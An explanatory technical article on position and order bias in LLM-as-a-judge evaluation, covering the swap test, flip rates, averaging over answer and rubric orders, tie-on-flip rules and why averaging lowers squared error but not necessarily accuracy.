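# Making AI judges invariant by averaging over transformations, and what the averaging hides

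## How an AI judge is tested by swapping its inputs

An AI judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text written by other language models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, filter training data and supply the preference signals that newer models learn from, because human ratings are slow and expensive. A judge can receive one answer, two or a longer list, and return a score, a ranking or a choice, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

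An AI judge that compares two answers often changes its verdict when the answers swap places, a well-documented defect. The usual remedies query the model on several arrangements of the same input and combine the results, so the final verdict cannot depend on the order. That verdict may still be bad, and averaging can make it harder to tell.

### Pairwise judging

A pairwise judgment needs a prompt, two answers to it and an instruction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides a template for this, along with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for testing chatbots. The template starts with an instruction to act as an impartial judge and a list of criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, followed by the user's question and the answers of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The model writes a short explanation, then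 gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie.

An evaluator can read that verdict as text or as probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The text shows only the letter that the model wrote, while the probabilities of the label tokens "A", "B" and "C" also show the margin between them, so the evaluator can distinguish a verdict with a probability of 0.51 from one with 0.99.

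An evaluator cannot always read the margin directly. Most providers of the models tested in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) do not reveal token probabilities, so the evaluator must repeat the comparison with some randomness switched on and count the verdicts. Written reasoning also pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. For GPT-4o's comparisons on MT-Bench, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports an average spread of 0.012 when the model reasoned first and 0.114 when it did not, on a scale from 0 to 1.

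Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y and may not declare a tie. It prefers X with probability p1 = 0.9 when X comes first and with probability p2 = 0.3 when X comes second.

Both numbers describe answer X, whichever slot it is in, but the model's output describes the slots. With X in second place, Y carries the label A, and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7. Someone who compared the outputs directly would see 0.9 and 0.7 for "A" and might call the judge steady, although it picked a different answer each time. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by relabeling the verdicts from the swapped order, so that A counts as B, B counts as A, and a tie stays a tie.

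### The swap test

In the swap test, a judge compares the same two answers in both orders. If the preferred answer changes, the pair counts as a flip. The judge in the example flips because p1 is above one half and p2 is below it.

Zheng and colleagues give a full example of GPT-4 reversing its judgment when two answers were swapped. The answers were about business etiquette in Japan, and GPT-4 favoured whichever came first. In one order, it rated the first answer as more detailed and better organised, citing its coverage of dress code and language. In the other order, it rated the other answer as more detailed, citing its advice on titles and eye contact. Each explanation reads well by itself. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order influence the decision.

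The flip rate is the share of answer pairs for which a judge selects a different answer when their order is swapped. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) use this definition in *Will the Judge Flip?*, where judges had to choose a winner. When judges may declare ties, some studies also count a change from a win to a tie as a flip, so flip rates from different sources are not always comparable.

Counting flips misses order effects that are too small to change the judge's pick. A judge with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.6 picks X both times and passes, even though the order changed its preference by 30 percentage points.

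Position bias, a systematic preference for the answer in a particular slot, differs from the flip rate. Suppose a judge flips on 20 pairs out of 100, choosing the first slot both times on ten of them and the second slot both times on the other ten. Each slot wins exactly half of the 200 verdicts, so a statistic that measures how far the first slot's share departs from 50% would show no position bias, even though a fifth of the pairs flipped.

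Testing only one order cannot separate a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. Zhang and colleagues show this with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In their model, the log-odds for X equal a preference term plus a position term when X comes first, and the preference term minus the position term when X comes second. In the running example, the log-odds are about 2.2 and −0.8, which gives a preference term of 0.7 and a position term of 1.5 in favour of the first answer. An evaluator who ran only the first order would have only the 2.2 and could not split it into the two terms. The model simplifies by treating the position term as fixed for each judge, though the evidence below shows that it varies across tasks.

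A bias toward the first position can also be confused with a bias toward the label "A", because the first answer usually carries that label. Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants to separate the two. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of pairs under the default names and on 11.2% after the renaming. Much of its apparent bias toward the first position was a bias toward the name "Assistant A", an example of the label prior discussed in a later section.

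### Why the test needs no gold label, and what it therefore misses

To check whether a judge is right, an evaluator needs a gold label, which is a trusted verdict from experts or from a checkable answer. Gold labels cost money, and people dispute the ones for open-ended writing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) observes that researchers have mostly validated AI judges by correlating their scores with human ones, though the field has little agreement on what counts as human judgment or how to collect it.

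An evaluator can use the swap test without knowing which answer is better. Swapping the order of two answers does not change their wording, so the better answer in one order is also the better answer in the other. If the judge picks a different winner after the swap, its verdicts contradict each other. The swap test is an example of an invariance test, which changes the input in a way that should not matter and checks that the verdict stays the same.

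The flip rate gives a lower bound on the judge's error rate without any labelled pairs. If one answer in each pair is better and the judge must choose, a flip means that exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong. A judge that flips on 40% of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 20% of its verdicts across the two orders.

The flip rate sets no upper limit on how often a judge is wrong. A program that always picked the longer answer would almost never change its verdict when the answers were swapped, but it could be wrong any fraction of the time. In measurement terms, the swap test measures a kind of reliability (whether the verdict stays the same) rather than validity (whether the verdict is right).

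Shaik and colleagues measured the gap by running four small open-weight judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark whose gold labels rest on objective correctness. In the original order, the judges' verdicts matched the gold label 60–69% of the time on pairs that did not flip and 47–51% on pairs that did. On flipping pairs, the accuracies of the two orders must add up to 100%, so the low second figure is less informative than it looks. The result for stable pairs matters more, because the judges gave the same answer twice and were still wrong on roughly a third of them. Stronger judges do far better on the benchmark (Norman and colleagues measured about 96% agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), but that result concerns their validity, and measuring it required gold labels.

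An evaluator can test a judge's reliability by repeating the identical input or by swapping the order of the answers, and a judge may pass one check and fail the other. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues audited, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest preference for one answer position and the third-lowest chance-corrected agreement with JudgeBench's gold labels. But its test–retest reliability was 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts on every rerun.

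### When flips occur

Many flips could be due to chance. A judge that draws its verdict at random with p1 = p2 = 0.5 has no position bias, yet it will name different winners on half of all swaps. So a swap test needs a control in which the order stays the same. Shaik and colleagues ran both on 100 pairs. No verdict changed when they repeated the original order, but between 19 and 47 changed when they swapped the answers, depending on the judge. They had switched off random sampling, though, so repeating the same order was almost guaranteed to give the same verdicts.

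*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study devoted to position bias, used a stricter control. It covered 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. The questions came from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a benchmark of software design and development. Each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of one fixed baseline model on MT-Bench, and the answers of ten models with a human's on DevBench.

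The study uses three metrics:

- *Repetition stability* is the share of repeated trials on the identical input that return the most common verdict, averaged over inputs. A value of 1 means that the verdict never varies.
- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge returns the same result in both orders. Without ties it equals 1 minus the flip rate.
- *Preference fairness* gives the direction of the inconsistency. It runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, through 0 to +1, for a judge that always picks the second.

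Preference fairness multiplies the number of flips towards each slot by that slot's share of all flips, then subtracts the first slot's result from the second's. Suppose 100 pairs produce 30 flips, 24 towards the first slot and 6 towards the second. The raw score is 6 × 0.2 − 24 × 0.8 = −18, which becomes −0.18 when the possible range of −100 to +100 is rescaled to −1 to +1. A judge that rarely flips scores near zero even if all its flips are towards the same slot.

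Five of the judges show the spread:

| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Stability, DevBench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
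| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

Chance does not explain these flips. Shi and colleagues measured stability using random sampling at a temperature of 1, and most judges still scored above 0.85. GPT-4o almost always gave the same verdict when an MT-Bench input was repeated, but it gave a different result on about a quarter of the swaps.

A judge's position bias can also change from task to task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no bias on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second slot on DevBench, while GPT-4 was balanced on MT-Bench and slightly favoured the first slot on DevBench. A correction based on the bias measured on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another.

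The study's best-known finding is that judges flip most when the two answers are about equally good. This held for every judge and is to be expected, since a small effect of order can change only a close decision. But part of the pattern follows from how the study defined the quality gap. Shi and colleagues had no outside measure of quality, so they used the distance of a model's win rate from one half, and they counted every inconsistent pair as half a win. Frequent flips therefore tend to pull a model's win rate towards one half. The gap can never exceed half the position consistency, so a gap of 0.4 implies consistency of at least 0.8. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Peiyi Wang and others, who measured the gap with scores and found a relation in the same direction, so the relation is probably real, but its strength in these data is hard to judge.

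Answer length mattered very little for predicting position consistency. In a regression on MT-Bench, dropping length raised the unexplained variation by about 0.1%, while dropping either the quality gap or the judge's identity raised it by about 25%. On DevBench, the judge's identity mattered most, and dropping it multiplied the unexplained variation by 2.5.

Most of these judges date from 2023 and 2024, but judges measured in 2026 still differ widely. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro split its verdicts almost evenly between the two slots, to within 0.2 percentage points. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *OSCAR* that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs.

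### Four remedies

Call the language model that gives one verdict on one arrangement of the input the raw judge. Four remedies start from its output.

1. Judging both orders and averaging takes the mean of p1 and p2 and declares the answer with the higher mean the winner.
2. The tie-on-flip rule declares a winner only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise records a tie.
3. Permuting the options runs the raw judge on several or all assignments of answers to slots and labels, and combines the verdicts for each answer.
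4. Dividing out the label prior estimates how much probability the model gives to a label such as "A" whatever answer stands behind it, and removes that factor from the verdict.

A procedure that queries the raw judge on several arrangements and combines the results into one verdict is an averaged judge.

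## Judging both orders and averaging the scores

The simplest averaged judge needs two calls. The evaluator runs the raw judge with X first, runs it again with Y first, restates both results as verdicts on the same answer and takes their mean. Let J(X, Y) stand for the probability that the raw judge prefers X when X comes first and Y second. The averaged probability for X is then

J̄(X, Y) = ½ [J(X, Y) + 1 − J(Y, X)].

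*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) applies this formula to a pairwise judge whose verdicts are the reward for training another model. In the running example, J(X, Y) is 0.9 and J(Y, X) is 0.7, so the average for X is ½ (0.9 + 1 − 0.7) = 0.6. Starting from the other order gives 0.4 for Y, which is the same verdict. Liu and colleagues call this swap-and-average, as opposed to showing each pair once in a random order, which takes half as many judge calls.

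The "1 −" relabels the second verdict so that both verdicts score X. Without it, the mean would be 0.8, which measures the judge's preference for the first slot rather than the merits of X. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, measured the effect of omitting this step on multiple-choice questions. They gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B 500 science questions, shuffled the four options of each into 16 orders, and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 94.6% of the questions when they translated each letter back into its option before counting, and on 24.4%, about chance, when they didn't.

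### Balanced Position Calibration

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, named the procedure Balanced Position Calibration, in work that first appeared in 2023. Their judge gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, and the evaluator collects k judgments in each order. Write S_i(R) for the score of answer R in the i-th judgment with R in first place, and S′_i(R) for its score in the i-th judgment with R in second place. The calibrated score is

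CS(R) = [S_1(R) + … + S_k(R) + S′_1(R) + … + S′_k(R)] / 2k,

and the answer with the higher calibrated score wins. Take k = 1 and suppose that X scores 9 in first place and 7 in second, while Y scores 8 in first place and 7 in second. X wins 9–7 when it comes first, and Y wins 8–7 when it comes first, so the raw judge flips. The calibrated scores are 8 for X and 7.5 for Y, and X wins.

The test used 80 questions from the Vicuna benchmark, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an early open-weight chatbot. Three of the authors independently labelled every pair as a win, tie or loss, and the majority label became the gold label. With no correction applied, swapping the answers changed GPT-4's result on 37 of the 80 pairs and ChatGPT's on 66. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

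Wang, Li and colleagues report that their calibration methods raised GPT-4's agreement with the gold labels from 52.7% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 58.8%. Most of that gain has nothing to do with order. It comes from asking for an explanation before the scores and from averaging several samples. The fair comparison holds the number of judgments at six and changes only how they divide between the orders:

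| Judge | Six judgments in one random order | Three judgments in each order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| ChatGPT | 55.6% | 58.8% |

On 80 questions, these gains amount to about one question for GPT-4 and between two and three for ChatGPT. The gains are in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to distinguish them from chance. The labels were also noisy. On average, annotators matched the majority on only 71.7% of pairs, even though each annotator's own vote counted toward that majority.

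The average hides how much the individual judgments disagreed, but that disagreement can help identify which pairs humans should check. Wang, Li and colleagues calculated the entropy of the 2k verdicts on each pair, which is high when the verdicts are divided, and sent the most divided 20% of pairs to human annotators. GPT-4's agreement with the gold labels rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Much of this gain comes simply from replacing GPT-4's verdicts with human ones, which follow the same majority opinion that defines the gold labels. Correcting a random fifth of the pairs would have raised agreement to about 70%. The remaining four points or so come from using entropy to choose the pairs.

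### Averaging probabilities, scores or votes

An evaluator can average hard votes, scores or probabilities, and the choice matters most when the judge changes its verdict after the order is swapped. In the running example, the two hard votes cancel, so the tie-on-flip rule would record a tie. Averaging the probabilities favors X, because the judge's preference for X in one order is stronger than its preference for Y in the other. Scores from 1 to 10 also show how strong a preference is, but only in coarse steps.

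In their 2025 study of judgment distributions, Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much the extra detail in a probability distribution helps. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, reasoned briefly and then chose between "first better", "equal" and "second better". They combined the two orders either by reducing each to a single verdict and then combining the verdicts, or by averaging the two aligned probability distributions before deriving a verdict. They also compared taking the most likely verdict with taking the mean, which weights each verdict by its probability. Picking the correct winner earned one point, a tie half a point and the wrong winner nothing. RewardBench is a set of 2,985 answer pairs with human preference labels.

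| Method | Accuracy, RewardBench | Squared error, RewardBench | Accuracy, MT-Bench | Squared error, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely verdict per order, then combine | 56.7% | 0.240 | 57.5% | 0.192 |
| Average distributions, then most likely verdict | 73.1% | 0.265 | 78.1% | 0.222 |
| Mean verdict per order, then combine | 73.2% | 0.207 | 78.2% | 0.144 |
| Average distributions, then mean verdict | 73.2% | 0.222 | 78.1% | 0.155 |

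Averaging does not change accuracy on pairs where the two orders agree, so the entire 16-point gain on RewardBench comes from pairs where they disagree. On those pairs, the stronger of the two conflicting preferences was usually correct. A gain that large also requires a judge that contradicts itself very often, so averaging can help much less when a judge seldom does.

Naming a winner on contested pairs raises the squared error, as the squared-error columns show. An average of 0.52 is rounded to a certain win, which produces a large error when the wrong answer gets the win. Leaving the average unrounded gave the same accuracy with a lower squared error. An evaluator with access to the probabilities should therefore average them and round only when a decision requires it.

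Rounding loses information even without an order effect. When GPT-4o scored the answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. Comparing the means of the same score distributions identified the better answer on 72% of those ties.

Averaging probabilities has less of an advantage over counting votes once written reasoning has pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. If a judge gives X a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.02 in the other, the average is 0.505. X wins only because the judge was one percentage point more confident in the first verdict than in the second, so the procedure is practically the same as counting votes.

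### Splitting the variance

The order effect is a form of noise, and we can work out exactly which part of the noise averaging removes. The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the chosen transformations produce. For an order swap, the orbit has two members, and the orbit average is the mean of the judge's aligned outputs over both.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, proved the general result while studying why neural networks benefit from training on transformed copies of their data. They assume that the transformations leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. Showing each pair in a random order guarantees this for swaps. Under that assumption, the orbit average is a conditional expectation: it is the output to expect from the raw judge when the pair is known and the order is not. The law of total variance then gives

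variance of raw outputs = variance of orbit averages + mean variance within orbits.

Suppose a judge scores one answer pair 0.9 and 0.3 in the two orders, and a second pair 0.6 and 0.2. The four scores have a variance of 0.075. The orbit averages are 0.6 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.01. The variance is 0.09 within the first orbit and 0.04 within the second, for a mean of 0.065. The variance between orbits and the mean variance within them add up to the total (0.01 + 0.065 = 0.075), so most of the variation in this judge's scores came from the order.

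Averaging removes the within-orbit part completely and leaves the between-orbit part unchanged. The between-orbit part contains whatever leads the judge to score one pair differently from another, whether or not it is quality. For example, a preference for longer answers is the same in both orders, so averaging does not reduce it.

### The guarantee for squared error

The strongest argument for averaging follows from this split. Let t be the truth about a pair, with t = 1 if X is better and t = 0 if Y is better. Swapping the answers does not change t. Write m for the average of p1 and p2, and d for half their difference, so that p1 = m + d and p2 = m − d. If the evaluator shows the pair once in a random order, the expected squared error is

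½ [(m + d − t)² + (m − d − t)²] = (m − t)² + d².

Suppose a judge gives a pair the score m + d in one order and m − d in the other, and the correct score is t. If the order is chosen at random, the expected squared error is (m − t)² + d², because the cross terms cancel. The averaged judge always returns m, so its squared error is (m − t)². The difference, d², is the variance of the score across the two orders. Averaging therefore never raises the expected squared error, and it lowers the error on every pair where the order changes the score.

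In the running example, m = 0.6 and d = 0.3. If X is truly better, the squared error is 0.01 in the first order and 0.49 in the second, so judging in one randomly chosen order gives an expected squared error of 0.25. Averaging the two scores gives a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16, which reduces the expected error by 0.09, or d².

We can calculate the reduction in error without a gold label, so it doesn't measure whether the judge is right. If Y is the better answer, the expected error is 0.45 for a random order and 0.36 for the average, again a reduction of 0.09. But a judge that returned 0.5 for every pair without reading anything would have an error of only 0.25.

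Imel and Jin (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, derived the same identity for a different transformation. They asked small language models for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its opposite, then averaged the first probability with one minus the second. They note that the average can do worse than the better of the two original wordings. The same is true of order swaps. In the running example, the first order alone has an error of 0.01, much lower than the average's error. But without gold labels, the evaluator can't tell which order is better.

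Chen and colleagues prove this guarantee for squared error and every other convex loss, meaning every measure for which the error of an average is never more than the average of the errors. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, prove a matching result for the outputs of a trained network. The logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, is also convex. When X is truly better, it falls from 0.65 for a random order to 0.51 for the average.

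The guarantee covers a fixed set of inputs, so it no longer applies once the verdicts influence what the judge sees next. Imel and Jin ran simulations in which each model's reports became part of its later prompts. After five rounds with evidence visible, averaging had a lower squared error than the two wordings did on average for all three models, but it beat the better wording for only one. A judge that supplies training rewards is in a similar position, because its verdicts shape the answers it will compare later.

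### Accuracy has no such guarantee

Evaluators usually report accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the right winner. Accuracy depends only on whether the judge's probability is above or below one half. The corresponding loss jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, so it is not convex and the proof fails.

Averaging improves accuracy in the running example. If X is better, the judge picks it half the time when the order is random, and every time when the scores are averaged to 0.6. But suppose a judge gives X a probability of 0.6 in first place and 0.1 in second, and X is still better. With a random order, this judge is also right half the time. Its average is 0.35, so with averaging it always picks Y and is always wrong, even though its mean squared error falls from 0.485 to 0.4225.

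When swapping the order flips the judge's verdict on a pair, averaging replaces a coin toss between the right and wrong answers with a fixed choice, the answer the judge preferred more strongly. This improves accuracy only if that answer tends to be correct. Accuracy did improve for Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, but that is an empirical result for one judge on one benchmark. The small gains that Wang, Li and colleagues found in 2023 were also gains in accuracy, so they do not follow from the theorem.

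Taking a majority vote over many versions can make a bad judgment worse. If each vote is independently wrong with probability 0.6, a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.65 and a majority of fifteen with probability 0.79. Tahmasebi and Weber observed this when models had to decide whether a small graph contained a cycle. The models leaned towards "yes" however the graph was written down. On graphs without a cycle, they answered "yes" 48% of the time in a single pass and 62% of the time when the rewritten versions were combined. Voting over the rewritten versions was less accurate than a single pass.

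### Exact and approximate invariance

Averaging over both orders makes the result exactly independent of the order, because the procedure makes the same two queries whichever order the evaluator starts from. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort, 2022) gives the general proof, which requires the transformations to form a group. This means that doing one after another yields a transformation in the set, and that every transformation has an inverse in the set. Transforming the input first then only reorders the terms of the average. The six orders of three answers form a group, and so do the three rotations (XYZ, YZX, ZXY). Averaging over just the rotations makes the result independent of rotation, but swapping the first two answers can still change it.

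The exactness also depends on reusing the same outputs. Imel and Jin record both reports once and derive both displays from that record. If the evaluator reruns the judge with random sampling, the new average can differ from the old one, although the order has no systematic effect on it.

Long lists make the full average unaffordable, since ten answers have 3,628,800 orders. Tahmasebi and Weber show that a random sample of orders approximates the full average, and that the number required grows with the logarithm of the size of the group. With n sampled orders and a group of size |G|, the typical deviation from the full average is at most

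(8/3) √(ln(|G|/δ) / n)

times the raw model's deviation, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten answers and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 515 orders to be sure of halving the order effect. Practice was much kinder. In their measurements on graph problems the deviation shrank roughly as 1/√n, so four orders would halve it and sixteen would reduce it to a quarter.

Taking more samples from one order cannot replace averaging over both. Tahmasebi and Weber prove this with two hypothetical models that behave identically on the original input but differently on its other versions. The models' averages over all versions favour different answers, but no number of queries on the original can tell the models apart. The difference can be large in practice. When Qwen2.5-7B had to find the tallest of eleven people from a list of comparisons, a vote over 16 attempts at the original text was right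 79% of the time. A vote over 16 rewritten versions, which reordered the comparisons and reworded some to use "shorter" instead of "taller", was right 99% of the time.

Averaging over paraphrases is less reliable because they don't form a group, can't all be listed, and sometimes change the meaning. Tahmasebi and Weber had one language model reword descriptions of graphs for another, and only 67% of the rewordings of 24-node graphs still described the same graph. Even after they discarded the faulty ones, the average over paraphrases was right 87% of the time when counting edges, compared with 100% for exact rewritings. When a model paraphrased its own inputs, it produced near duplicates, and averaging over them didn't help. Chen and colleagues explain that when a transformation preserves the input only approximately, averaging still reduces variance but adds bias, and the net effect can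 be harmful. An average over sampled paraphrases is therefore only roughly invariant, and the value it converges to may be slightly wrong.

A judge trained on both orders may still need the second call, because invariance learned in training may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits in four rotations, and the networks learned to give stable answers for rotated digits. But on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen, their answers varied more and more with rotation as training went on. Averaging the outputs at the time of use provides invariance on unfamiliar inputs too.

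### Permuting a scoring rubric

An order effect can arise even when the judge sees only one answer. The judge picks a score from a rubric that lists and describes the options, much as in a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of that list matters, using six open-weight judges and a five-point rubric. They created ten orders by rotating the list forwards and backwards. Each score appears twice in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time.

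Xu and colleagues then compared the average over the ten balanced orders with ten readings of the usual order from 1 to 5. The table gives the gain in correlation with human ratings on SummEval and on HANNA, a collection of short stories. An asterisk marks gains whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The bias columns give a chi-squared statistic, which increases as the judge's choices move further from 20% per place. It also increases with the size of the dataset, so values can be compared only within a column.

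| Judge | Bias, HANNA | Gain, HANNA | Bias, SummEval | Gain, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 166 | +0.075* | 640 | +0.083* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | +0.021 | 25 | +0.018* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27 | −0.009 | 266 | +0.050* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | +0.076* | 143 | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 243 | −0.004 | 370 | +0.035* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 395 | +0.070* | 1692 | +0.027* |

Balancing beat the fixed order in 8 of the 12 cells and never clearly lost to it. The table supports a looser version of Xu and colleagues' conclusion that permutation improves agreement with humans only for strongly biased judges. Agreement improved on both datasets for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B, which are both strongly biased. But it did not improve on HANNA for Gemma-3-12B, which is also strongly biased, and GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, had a small but clear gain on SummEval.

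The variance split helps explain the pattern. Averaging leaves the covariance between a judge's scores and the human ratings unchanged, because the ratings do not depend on the order of the rubric. It also shrinks the total variance of the scores, so a positive correlation can only rise. But this argument compares the average with a randomly chosen order. The baseline here was one particular order, and if that order happens to suit a judge well, averaging brings no improvement.

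Exact balance was unimportant. Ten random orders matched ten balanced ones within the margin of error in 10 of the 12 cells. Running the judges ten times on the fixed order gave only 8% of the gain from balancing, because they ran without random sampling and mostly gave the same answers each time. Averaging over three of the balanced orders gave 70% of the gain, and averaging over five gave 87%.

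Individual decisions can change a lot even when correlation changes little. When Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers per prompt, switching from the fixed order to the balanced average changed the top candidate on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B changed its first choice on 21–38% of them.

Averaging corrects only for the transformations it includes. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest shift was 0.8 points on the five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. Permuting the score options doesn't remove this effect, so an evaluator who wants to remove both effects has to permute the criteria too.

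## Counting a changed verdict as a tie

Averaging can produce a winner even when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. The tie-on-flip rule instead records a tie unless the same answer wins in both orders. Zheng and colleagues described this rule in 2023 as the conservative remedy for position bias and used it for their results on MT-Bench and on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply.

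A judge that may declare ties has nine possible pairs of verdicts, and seven of them end in a tie:

| | X wins with Y first | Tie with Y first | Y wins with Y first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X wins with X first** | X wins | tie | tie (flip) |
| **Tie with X first** | tie | tie | tie |
| **Y wins with X first** | tie (flip) | tie | Y wins |

In the running example, where the judge's probabilities for X are 0.9 and 0.3, the rule records a tie, whereas averaging gave X the win. The rule would also record a tie for 0.51 and 0.49, or for 0.99 and 0.01.

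This loss of detail does little harm to a leaderboard. Suppose the judge must choose a winner and the evaluator counts a tie as half a win. Two wins for X then score 1, a flip scores ½ and two losses score 0, so each score is the mean of the two votes. A chatbot's win rate over many pairs is therefore the same as if the evaluator had averaged the votes, and the squared-error guarantee for averaging applies to these scores. The rule can do harm when a single pair matters, for example when a developer needs the better of two answers as a training example.

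### Dropping flipped pairs, or marking them wrong

Some evaluators discard flipped pairs and report accuracy on the rest. This usually overstates the judge's accuracy, because flips occur mostly on close pairs, so the remaining pairs are easier.

Others count a judge as correct on a pair only if it picks the better answer in both orders. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, call this consistent accuracy. Let v_i be the winner that the judge picks for pair i in one order, v′_i its pick in the other order, and g_i the gold label. Then

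both-orders accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[v_i = g_i] · 1[v′_i = g_i],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and the sum runs over all n pairs.

For a judge that must choose, this score has a simple relation to ordinary accuracy. Every flip contains exactly one right verdict, so

both-orders accuracy = mean accuracy of the two orders − ½ × flip rate.

Take 100 pairs on which a judge is right in both orders 60 times, wrong in both 16 times, and flips 24 times. The same verdicts give three different scores:

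| Treatment of the 24 flips | Score |
|---|---|
| Half a point each (the mean accuracy of the two orders) | 72% |
| No points (both-orders accuracy) | 60% |
| Discarded | 79% |

A useless judge also scores lower when it has to be right in both orders. A judge that tosses a fair coin each time has a mean accuracy of 50% but a both-orders accuracy of 25%, and one that always picks the first answer has a both-orders accuracy of zero. So a judge with a both-orders accuracy of 45% can be right well over half the time.

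Singh and colleagues used the measure to test whether judges trained on the answers of older models could still assess the answers of newer, stronger ones. Scores fell for every judge they trained on an advanced mathematics dataset. But a five-point fall in both-orders accuracy can come from a five-point fall in mean accuracy, or from a ten-point rise in the flip rate with no change in mean accuracy. An evaluator also needs the flip rate to tell which happened.

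*JudgeBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, uses a more lenient rule. One answer in each of its pairs is objectively correct, so a tie is never the right verdict. If the judge prefers an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, the preferred answer wins. If the judge prefers different answers in the two orders, or declares a tie in both, the result counts as an error. The strict rule would count a win and a tie as a tie, so the choice of rule matters most for a judge that declares many ties.

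### Why verdicts flip

A verdict can change between the two orders because the answers are nearly equal, because the judge's output varies at random from one run to the next, or because the judge favours a position. We can separate the effects for a judge that draws each verdict at random from its own probabilities. As before, let m be the mean of p1 and p2, and d half their difference. If the two draws are independent, the chance of a flip is

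p1(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)p2 = 2m(1 − m) + 2d².

The first term comes from random variation and is present even when order has no effect. It is largest, at one half, when m = 0.5, which is where m should be when the answers are nearly equal. The second term comes from the order effect. In the running example the terms are 0.48 and 0.18, so the judge flips 66% of the time. A judge with no position bias, preferring X with probability 0.6 in both orders, would still flip 48% of the time.

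If the judge always reports its more likely verdict, the verdict doesn't vary at random, and it flips only when p1 and p2 are on opposite sides of one half. A flip is also more likely here when the two answers are nearly equal.

A tie is a sensible verdict when the answers are nearly equal, but a poor one when the verdict changed because of random variation or position bias. If the cause was random variation, more runs would reveal which answer the judge tends to prefer. If it was position bias, the change is evidence about the judge rather than the answers.

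Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged less consistently when two chatbots were close in quality. When it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, it gave the same result in both orders on 98.8% of pairs. The figure was 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 67.5% against Claude-v1, which was close to GPT-3.5 in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with humans both depend on this gap in quality. If so, an overall flip rate mostly reflects close comparisons, which often matter least for ranking models correctly.

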